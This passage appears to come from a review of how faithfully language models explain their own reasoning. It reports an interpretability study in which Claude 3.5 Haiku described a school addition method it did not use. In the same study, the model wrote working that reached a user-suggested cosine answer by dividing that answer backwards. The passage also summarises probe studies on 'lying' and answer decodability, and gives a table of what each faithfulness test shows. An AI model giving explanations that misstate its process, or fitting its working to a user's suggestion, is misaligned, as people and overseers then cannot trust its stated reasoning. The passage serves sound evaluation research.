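The same paper includes a case where the model's explanation was wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered that 36 + 59 is 95. When asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. The researchers found that the model had instead combined the results of two parallel routes. One estimated the sum, and the other computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9.

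Every step in the model's explanation is correct arithmetic, and the model would probably confirm each one if asked separately. The explanation would therefore pass a check for truth and factual consistency, even though the researchers found no sign that the model used the method it describes. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add through one process and learned to explain addition through another, by imitating explanations in its training text.

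In another case, the model had to calculate the cosine of a large number and multiply it by 5. The user suggested that the answer was 4. The model's written working gave the cosine as 0.8, but internally it had got 0.8 by dividing the suggested answer by 5. When the researchers changed the suggestion, the working changed to reach the new answer. With an easier calculation, the square root of 64, the model got 8 whatever the user suggested. A tester without access to the model's internals could also change the suggested answer and compare the results.

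These examples show that such mechanisms exist, but not how common they are. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to present successes. Even in those cases, the method captures only a small part of what happens inside the model, so if it finds no intermediate step like "Texas" for another question, the step may still be there.

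### When a probe disagrees with the answer

A probe can sometimes read the right answer from a model's internal activity when the model gives the wrong one. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) found that "lying", as some researchers have described this, was rarely a good description of what happened in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, two older models. On one set of general questions, GPT-J got 61.8% right and the probe 62.5%. The gap was much larger on a set of true and false statements, where GPT-J got 50.4% right and the probe 71.0%.

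Most disagreements occurred when the model or the probe was uncertain, and each did better on some questions. When both were confident and disagreed, only rarely was the probe alone right, except on the true-or-false statements. The probe also had an advantage because the researchers trained it on many labelled examples, while the model answered without any.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) point out in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* that a probe may be detecting the word the model is about to write. They used puzzles in which the model mentioned wrong candidates before reaching its answer. Just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate, a probe of its internal activity identified that candidate 96.6% of the time. A probe trained to find the final answer from the same activity was right only 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance.

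They found the reverse in Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions, where the final answer was much easier to read than the next candidate. The model, task and probe all differed, so they couldn't tell which caused the reversal. This result is closer to what Boppana and colleagues found on recall questions, and Boppana and colleagues' main conclusion still holds, particularly since forced answers agreed with their probe. But finding "Canberra" with a probe just before the model writes the word is weak evidence that the answer was settled earlier.

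### What each test allows an evaluator to say

A tester should report the result of a particular test instead of calling an explanation "faithful" in general. The claims below apply to the model and questions tested, and assume that repeating the test gives the same result.

| Test and result | What the evaluator can say | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives the same answer before any reasoning | It didn't need the written reasoning to reach this answer | Whether the reasoning made the answer more certain |
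| Changing a written step changes the answer to match | The answer follows this step when the step is in the text | Whether the model uses the step when it answers directly |
| Changing the first word of the reasoning changes the answer | The way the reasoning began affected the answer | Which of the later claims mattered |
| Real reasoning does better than filler of the same length | The content of the reasoning helped | Whether it helped as an argument or as a reminder |
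| Explanations improve predictions about altered questions | On average, they contain information about how the model decides | Whether a particular explanation is accurate |
| The model's edit to a text changes its own label | It can find a change that affects its decision | Whether the edited words caused the original decision |
| Swapping an internal step changes the answer to match | That step contributed to this answer | What other routes contributed |
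| A probe reads the answer before the model writes it | Information about the answer was present | Whether the model had settled on it or used it |
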